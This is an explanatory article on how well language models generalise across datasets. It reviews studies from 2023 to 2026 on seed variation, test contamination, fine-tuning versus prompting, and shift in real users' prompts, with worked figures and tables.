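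Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, tested where in the network the runs differ. They took the ten runs out of 100 that scored best on the same HANS pairs and the ten that scored worst, and joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. Joining a good run to a bad one barely reduced accuracy on MultiNLI unless the join came in roughly the last quarter of the network. The runs apparently built up similar information about the sentences and then used it differently.

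### Repetitions from 2026

Stacey and colleagues found that recent large language models are more robust on average, but this doesn't make a model more consistent between runs. Two studies from late 2026 found large differences between seeds.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech recognition model on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, six times with different random seeds. They then tested it on another dataset, Common Voice. The word error rate differed between seeds by at most 0.04 points on LibriSpeech's clean development set, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, where the seed with the best LibriSpeech score did worst. Every run began from identical weights, so the seed could affect training only through the order of the examples and through dropout, which randomly switches off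 parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off left most of the variation on the measures the team checked. With an eight-billion-parameter version of the model and three seeds, the range was 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the pretraining, which McCoy and colleagues had held fixed. They pretrained 278 copies of a small transformer on invented statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each copy to work out the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups. The copies' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to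 50%. In-domain accuracy, which had a median of 89%, was a poor guide to these results, because many copies that failed the mixed test scored high in-domain.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the copies 14 times each. Except in borderline cases, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Their model was a six-layer network trained on synthetic data, so it is far from certain that the same holds for full-sized models. If it does, repeated fine-tuning shows only part of the variation due to chance, because most teams start from a single downloaded pretrained model.

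### Following one fine-tuning run

All these comparisons use finished runs. In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues instead followed models through fine-tuning and asked whether a checkpoint that does well on one target dataset also does well on others.

They used four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2, a more recent open model. The models ranged from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested it on the other and on six more datasets: HANS, ANLI, RTE, SciTail (science exam questions turned into NLI pairs), WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) and PAWS (whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases). The prompt gave the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, and asked for "yes" or "no". The main experiment used only 128 training examples and three runs per model. The team removed neutral pairs, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

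These are average scores after training on SNLI, at the checkpoint with the best in-domain score:

| Tested on | OPT 2.7B | OPT 30B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.2 | 96.1 | 90.6 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | 78.6 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 74.1 | 76.8 | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 70.7 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 51.4 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 50.6 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 65.4 |
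| WNLI | 50.4 | 52.0 | 59.3 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 50.6 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B scores 16.1 points higher than OLMo2 32B on SciTail but 19.9 points lower on PAWS. Using only one of these datasets could therefore make either model look clearly better at generalising, depending on which dataset was chosen.

More training examples also helped on only some datasets. Going from 32 examples to 128 raised OLMo2 32B's score on SNLI from 67.7 to 98.0 and on MultiNLI from 59.0 to 84.1, but its SciTail score fell from 61.5 to 60.7.

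The team trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI, so target drops can also be calculated from their tables. For all seven models, as for the six from 2017 and 2018, the source drop is larger from SNLI to MultiNLI and the target drop is larger from MultiNLI to SNLI. For OPT 30B, the source drop is 10.1 points from SNLI to MultiNLI and 2.2 points in the other direction, and the target drops are 3.0 and 9.3 points, respectively. Both training sets had 128 examples this time, so their sizes can't explain the reversal, but the scores used to calculate the 9.3-point drop varied a good deal between runs.

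### Partial correlation

Following one model keeps its size fixed, but fine-tuning still improves its general quality, and that alone will make scores on most test sets rise together during a run. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation, which measures whether two scores move together after accounting for a third.

An invented example with four checkpoints and two target datasets, X and Y, shows the steps:

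| Checkpoint | In-domain | X | X predicted | X residual | Y | Y predicted | Y residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 | 54 | 2 | 49 | 52 | −3 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 64 | 66 | −2 | 67 | 68 | −1 |
| 4 | 90 | 74 | 72 | 2 | 75 | 76 | −1 |

The first step is to fit a line that predicts each target score from the in-domain score. Here, each in-domain point is worth 0.6 points on X and 0.8 on Y. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score then leaves the residual, which is how much better or worse the checkpoint did than its in-domain score would suggest. The last step is to correlate the two columns of residuals:

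ρ = Σ e_X e_Y / √(Σ e_X² · Σ e_Y²) = −16 / √(16 × 36) = −0.67

The ordinary correlation between X and Y in this example is 0.85, but nearly all of it comes from the general improvement during training. Checkpoints that did better than expected on X tended to do worse than expected on Y.

The residual is similar to effective robustness, except that the prediction comes from other checkpoints of the same model rather than from other models. Boglioni and colleagues mainly predicted with a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and found that the choice made little difference.

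### No stable pattern

If generalisation were a single ability that a model gains or loses during fine-tuning, the residuals on different target datasets should rise and fall together. A weaker expectation is that they do so for similar datasets, such as HANS and PAWS, which both contain sentence pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings.

Boglioni and colleagues found no such regularity. The partial correlation between two target datasets could be strongly positive in one model and negative in another. The correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models, and training on MultiNLI gave similar results to training on SNLI. During training, the OPT models' scores on other datasets rose and fell between checkpoints, while the OLMo2 models' scores were fairly steady.

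This result may mean that generalisation consists of separate abilities that develop differently in each model, or the correlations may be too noisy to show a pattern. The study can't fully distinguish between these explanations.

Noise is a serious problem where models barely beat guessing. OPT 30B scored 52.0 on WNLI and 49.7 on PAWS, so most of the change in its scores between checkpoints on these datasets is probably chance, and chance changes on one dataset don't correlate with changes on another. Noise also weakens real correlations. If two sets of residuals would correlate at 0.8 without noise, and independent noise makes up half the variance of each, the measured correlation will be about 0.4.

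Three runs per model are also few, given how much the runs differed. OLMo2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI after training on MultiNLI, with a spread of 24.8 points either way, about what two runs at 96% and one at 53% would produce. Saving more checkpoints adds less evidence than it seems to, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training and two slowly drifting scores can correlate strongly by chance. The most useful repetition would be to train one model many more times and check whether its correlations keep the same sign.

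Training on two-way labels, without neutral pairs, teaches a model only to tell entailment from contradiction. SciTail has no contradictions, only entailment and neutral pairs. Boglioni and colleagues presumably kept its neutral pairs as "no" examples, since otherwise only one answer would remain. If so, OLMo2's low score on SciTail may partly reflect the lack of neutral pairs in its training data. OPT had the same mismatch between training and test data and did much better, so this can't be the whole explanation.

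The team also checked whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. The checks were inconclusive in most cases, though they suggested that the models hadn't memorised the test sets outright. If a model had seen a test set, its residuals there could reflect memory more than inference.

### Papers that use a single second dataset

The score table, which doesn't depend on the partial correlations, is enough to show that one target dataset is a poor basis for calling a model or training method better at generalising. Boglioni and colleagues say that most work still relies on a single target dataset per task. A good score on MultiNLI after training on SNLI is evidence about MultiNLI and perhaps similar datasets, but OPT 30B scored 86.0 on MultiNLI and 49.7 on PAWS.

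Adding a second test set doesn't help much if it is poorly chosen. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) studies training small models to imitate larger ones. It trains on MultiNLI and tests on HANS and SNLI. HANS is a challenge set for three shortcuts, and SNLI shares MultiNLI's writing procedure, so neither shows how a model would do on NLI examples collected by another team in another way. For sentiment, where suitable data are easier to find, the same paper uses four target datasets, ranging from social media posts to financial news.

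Testing a finished model on more datasets takes little compute because it requires no further training. Repeating the training takes much more, and for the largest models few teams could manage even the six runs in the speech experiment. A team that can train only once can still report results for each target dataset separately, so that readers can see whether an improvement appears on most of them or comes from just one.

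## Large language models trained on most of the web

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on SICK. Google had pretrained BERT on books and Wikipedia, so nearly everything it learned about entailment labels came from SNLI. Developers now pretrain language models on a large part of the public web, which probably includes copies of SNLI and SICK, as well as papers that discuss their examples. A model may therefore have been trained on both datasets before anyone fine-tunes it on SNLI, so SNLI can't be assumed to be its only source of entailment labels.

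### Pretraining shift and fine-tuning shift

Test data can differ from a model's pretraining data, its fine-tuning data, or both. If a current model is fine-tuned on SNLI, SICK differs from its fine-tuning data but may appear in its pretraining data. An article published last week would not be in either dataset.

Few researchers can choose a model's pretraining data, and companies that sell access to closed models rarely let anyone inspect it. But researchers can choose the fine-tuning examples and their number and format. They can also fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model, one on the source dataset and one on the target dataset. Since both copies share their pretraining, the target drop between them comes from the fine-tuning, apart from chance variation between runs. A source drop can also come from pretraining, because it compares one model's scores on two test sets, and the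 model may have seen more of one than of the other.

Contamination can still distort a target drop. Suppose a model has memorized the right answers to a share m of the target's test examples and keeps them through fine-tuning. A score of s on the target then becomes 100m + (1 − m)s. If m is 25%, an in-domain score of 80 becomes 85 and a cross-dataset score of 60 becomes 70, so the target drop shrinks by a quarter, from 20 points to 15. If the source's in-domain score is 85 and its test set is clean, the source drop shrinks from 25 points to 15.

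For a prompted model, the source is the dataset or domain that the prompt's examples came from. A model given only instructions therefore has no source, and neither drop is defined. Its scores on two datasets can still differ, as GPT-4o's did on SciFact and HealthVer, but that difference combines the effects of difficulty, labelling rules and contamination.

### Checking for contamination

The usual check for test examples in the pretraining data looks for long runs of words that occur in both. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, note that this method works at large scale and finds exact or nearly exact copies, but can miss copies that keep the meaning and change the words. MGSM, for example, contains 250 arithmetic word problems that people translated from the English dataset GSM8K into ten other languages. A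 model that had memorised the English answers could use them on the Swahili versions, although the two texts share hardly any words.

The check can also give false positives. SNLI's premises are photo captions that were online before SNLI existed, so finding a premise in the pretraining data doesn't mean that the hypothesis or the label was there too. And a match shows only that an example was in the pretraining data. The model may not have retained it.

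Researchers who can't see the pretraining data can hide the part of the input that a model should need, much as the hypothesis-only test does in NLI. *EPIQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions about epidemiology articles. On questions about facts stated in the article, removing the article lowered the average score of 14 models from 78% to 12%. On questions that require inference, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking, still scored 53.8% without the article, against 70.3% with it. The model may have remembered the articles, used general knowledge, or used clues in the question and options. Wei and colleagues say their tests can't separate these explanations. Boglioni and colleagues' checks on their NLI test sets were also mostly inconclusive.

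### Fine-tuning and prompting compared on equal terms

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, tested fine-tuning and few-shot prompting on challenge sets, using the same models (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and the same number of examples for both. By then, many researchers believed that few-shot prompting generalised better, because fine-tuned models had so often turned out to rely on shortcuts. The paper pointed out that earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes, so the difference in generalisation could have come from size.

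Under these conditions, Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could generalise well and that the two methods generalised about equally. Results for both varied widely and depended on the model's size and the number of examples. The findings also held for a second family of models, Pythia, and for fine-tuning with LoRA. Changing a model's weights therefore does not always make it generalise poorly. But the study covered fine-tuning on only a few examples, and training on a whole dataset may fit a model more closely to that dataset.

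Later in 2023, Calderon and colleagues returned to an unequal comparison. They gave GPT-4 four examples in its prompt and compared it with the best of their fine-tuned models, none of which had more than 737 million parameters. These are average scores for five of the seven tasks:

| Task | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, cross-domain | GPT-4, in-domain | GPT-4, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
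| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Aspect-based opinion | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Summarisation | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Title writing | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

Calderon and colleagues concluded that prompted models often do better across domains. GPT-4 did better in three of the seven tasks, all of them in this table. In aspect-based opinion, the fine-tuned model lost 27.2 points and GPT-4 only 3.1, but their cross-domain scores were within a point of each other. GPT-4 lost less mainly because it had scored 23 points lower in-domain. The prompted question-answering models that lay above Awadalla and colleagues' line had a similar advantage.

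Like Mosbach and colleagues, Stacey and colleagues kept the model fixed, but they found that fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples lowered scores on harder NLI datasets. Both findings could be right if fine-tuning makes a model worse on other datasets only after it has seen enough examples from one, although the studies also used different models and test sets.

### Six unseen medical datasets in Italian

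In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (February 2026) compare prompting and fine-tuning on more practical tasks. They wanted models small enough for a hospital with little computing power, so they fine-tuned models with one to two billion parameters on a mixture of Italian medical datasets and kept six other datasets for testing. Three of the six involve entity recognition (marking terms such as diseases in a text), and the other three consist of multiple-choice exam questions.

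Averaged over the six, fine-tuning beat prompting by 11.9 points for Llama, 6.1 for Qwen and 3.9 for Gemma, which had also had extra pretraining on Italian medical text. (The figure for Gemma is probably a slip, since its six separate scores imply a gain of 6.9.) Ferrazzi and colleagues concluded that training improves generalisation, though by much less than it improves in-domain scores. Separating the two tasks changes that conclusion. These are averages over three unseen datasets each:

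| Model | Entity recognition, prompted | Entity recognition, fine-tuned | Exam questions, prompted | Exam questions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.6 | 39.7 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.3 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.6 | 44.6 | 41.9 | 34.0 |

All of the improvement is in entity recognition. On exam questions, fine-tuning made no difference to two models and lowered Qwen's score by 7.9 points. Yet it raised scores by 8 to 23 points on the same kind of questions from MedExpQA, the exam dataset in the training mixture. Training on 434 MedExpQA examples evidently didn't help the models with other medical exams.

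The entity recognition datasets also differ in how closely they match the training data. One applies the same definition of a clinical entity to different notes, and fine-tuning added 24.7 points on average. Another labels diseases under a slightly different definition, and the gain was 22.6 points. The last covers cognitive symptoms, a type of entity the models had never trained on, and the gain fell to 10.7 points. With so few datasets, this pattern is only suggestive, but when only the notes changed, Llama's score on clinical entities fell only from 56.0 to 51.4.

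The prompted models had one advantage, because they were given four examples from each unseen dataset and the fine-tuned models were given none. The fine-tuned models still performed better on every entity recognition dataset.

The much larger Qwen3-32B, with four examples in its prompt, averaged 61.7 on the six unseen datasets, compared with 39.3 for the best small model. On the datasets used for training, the fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B beat it by 9.2 points. A hospital choosing between these two models by in-domain scores would pick the one that does much worse on new data. The study reports no model trained on any of the six unseen datasets, so it gives no target drops, although two of the exam datasets have training sets of 10,000 and 182,000 questions.

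### Reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers that it generates itself. Training on its own reasoning could plausibly make a model depend less on the wording of one dataset, but there is little evidence for this from datasets of a single task.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 English questions from GSM8K, without the answers. The model translated each question into other languages, then tried to answer it 32 times in each language. The reward for an answer was the logarithm of its share of all the attempts. An answer given in 60% of attempts received −0.5 and one given in 5% received −3.0, so the model was trained to favor the answer it gave most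 often across languages. A wrong answer would also get a high reward if the model gave it consistently.

The team tested the models on MGSM, whose problems come from GSM8K's test set, and on two harder collections of mathematics problems in several languages, MMATH and PolyMath. They compared their method with S1, which uses supervised fine-tuning on English reasoning, and LIDR, which trains a model to prefer some solutions to others:

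| Model and training | MGSM | MMATH | PolyMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 44.2 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| LIDR | 54.6 | 67.0 | 16.2 |
| S1, supervised | 55.9 | 74.7 | 20.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.3 | 74.3 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no further training | 55.2 | 72.2 | 17.5 |
| LIDR | 65.7 | 70.5 | 15.2 |
| S1, supervised | 75.6 | 77.4 | 19.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.9 | 78.4 | 20.9 |

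Reinforcement learning raised the 14B model's score by 21.7 points on MGSM, 6.2 on MMATH and 3.4 on PolyMath. The different starting scores explain only part of the difference between these gains, because the odds of a right answer, the measure used in the comparisons across many models, also rose by different factors: 2.7 on MGSM, 1.4 on MMATH and 1.2 on PolyMath. Much of the MGSM gain came from languages in which the model had been weak. Its German score rose by 27.6 points, while its English score rose by only 4.2, from 84.2 to 88.4.

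Elhady and colleagues describe their method as the best at generalising, but its lead over supervised fine-tuning is small. On MMATH the lead disappears for the smaller models, with S1 ahead by 0.4 points with the 7B model and 5.0 points with a 1.5B model. The methods also used different training material, and S1's answers were about three times as long, so the table can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A fair test would train the same model on the same problems with both methods. It would also train copies of the model on the harder collections, because target drops can't be calculated without them.

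LIDR most clearly failed to transfer. It raised the 14B model's score on MGSM by 10.5 points but lowered its scores on both harder collections.

### Rebuilding a test from newer documents

A model can't have trained on a document that appeared after its release. Wei and colleagues used this to check their benchmark, EpiQAL. They had built the original from 500 articles in a journal on neglected tropical diseases, with Qwen3-30B-A3B writing the questions. Part A covers facts stated in the article, and part B covers inferences that combine several findings. Part C leaves out the article's discussion section and requires the model to identify which conclusion the rest supports. Three other models voted on every answer option, and a human reviewer decided the borderline cases. Each part has 475 to 479 questions.

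The team then ran the same procedure on 96 articles that the journal published in March 2026, and tested 14 models on the new questions. All the models except DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking had come out before the articles. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.94 for part A, 0.95 for part B and 0.96 for part C. Wei and colleagues concluded that memorised articles weren't driving the rankings.

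Rankings alone wouldn't reveal contamination that helped every model equally, because the order would stay the same. The average scores are more informative, and they changed by only 0.4, 1.6 and −0.3 points on the three parts. But contamination had little opportunity to raise scores anyway, because the questions were new in both versions and the models were given the article.

Wei and colleagues also changed the journal and, separately, the model that wrote the questions. For the journal, they report scores but no rank correlations, so the second row below comes from correlating the scores they print:

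| What changed | Articles | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Journal | 82 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Model that wrote the questions | 50 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On part B, rankings changed more when the journal changed than when the date did, although the two new tests were similar in size. The new journal covers a wider range of epidemiology, including chronic disease. Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.8% on the original part B and 72.2% on the new journal's version. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the questions, average scores rose from 77% to 88% on part A but fell from 52% to 40% on part B and from 49% to 37% on part C. With only 50 articles, chance could explain some of the lower correlations in the last row.

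The high correlations for the newer articles therefore show that the results are repeatable under one procedure. Similarly, scores fell only slightly when Miller and colleagues rebuilt SQuAD from other Wikipedia articles, and this small fall did not predict the much larger one on Amazon reviews. A rebuilt test is also useful only for a limited time, because developers may include the March 2026 articles in later models' pretraining data.

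### Shift in real users' prompts

People who deploy a language model care more about what their users will ask than about a second benchmark. Seegmiller and Preum studied this in April 2026 with a framework called LENS. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept only the opening prompts and replies that a filter had classed as English, which left 479,000 examples.

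They divided these by time, by type of user (how early a person started and how often they wrote) and by place, such as California or Tokyo. This gave 192 pairings of a training group with a different test group. For each pairing they fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the training group and one on prompts from the test group. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better reply to 100 new prompts from the test group. The design is close to a target drop, with a win or loss in place of a difference in scores. The results are averages over three models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters:

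| What differs | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Trained on the other group: loses | Trained on the other group: wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

MAUVE uses a model's internal representations to compare two sets of texts, and scores them from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (no detectable difference). Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other, so all three divisions reflect real differences in what people ask. Both the shift and the loss rate grew with the time between the training and test prompts.

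Seegmiller and Preum summarise the effect as an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons lost, not the size of the fall in quality. A model whose replies were always slightly worse would lose every comparison. The average also hides the contrast between the rows. When only time differed, the model with older training data lost 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is close to even.

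The similarity measure doesn't explain that contrast. Prompts from different types of user resembled each other slightly more than prompts from different periods did, yet the loss rate across user types was twice as high. Part of the reason is that the older and newer training sets both included the earliest months. Repeated prompts may also have contributed. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but noticed that frequent users often reused a template and changed only a few words. The training data for a model trained on the test group could therefore have included near-copies of its test prompts, which is the fine-tuning equivalent of contamination.

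It would also help to compare two models trained on separate random samples of the same group. They should win about equally often, and any other result would point to a fault in the set-up. The study made random pairings to measure similarity but doesn't report win rates for them. Some of the shift between places may also be a change of language that the English filter missed, since one of the printed examples from Paris is in French.

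### Whether prompting has made the test obsolete

It is easy to argue for retiring the classic test, which was designed for models that learned a task from only one dataset. A person with a new task can now describe it to a large model without training anything. The choice of examples in the prompt also seems to matter little. In Calderon and colleagues' study, taking them from another domain lowered GPT-4's score by at most one point on average in six of the seven tasks. There may also be no meaningful "other" dataset left for testing a model pretrained on most of the web.

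Cross-dataset tests still matter partly because people still fine-tune language models. Calderon and colleagues defended fine-tuning in 2023 on grounds of cost, and hospitals that couldn't run a large model had the same reason in 2026. Developers also train large models further on particular collections of problems, and the results on GSM8K show that most of an impressive gain can be limited to problems similar to the training data.

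Prompting also leaves the problem of labelling rules unsolved. In aspect-based opinion analysis, GPT-4 scored 51.0 with four examples from the right domain, while a far smaller model trained on that domain scored 74.4. Four examples were apparently too few to show what the labellers wanted. A prompted model applies some rule of its own, and its score depends on how well that rule matches the dataset's. For example, GPT-4o had difficulty with SICK, where it sometimes assumed that two sentences described the same scene.

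Researchers can also adapt the test to prompted models by taking the prompt's examples first from one dataset and then from the other, and testing the model on both datasets each time. This gives all four scores needed for the source and target drops in both directions, without any training. Calderon and colleagues did this across domains in 2023, mostly within single datasets. Repeating it with a current model and two independently built datasets would cost little more than the queries.
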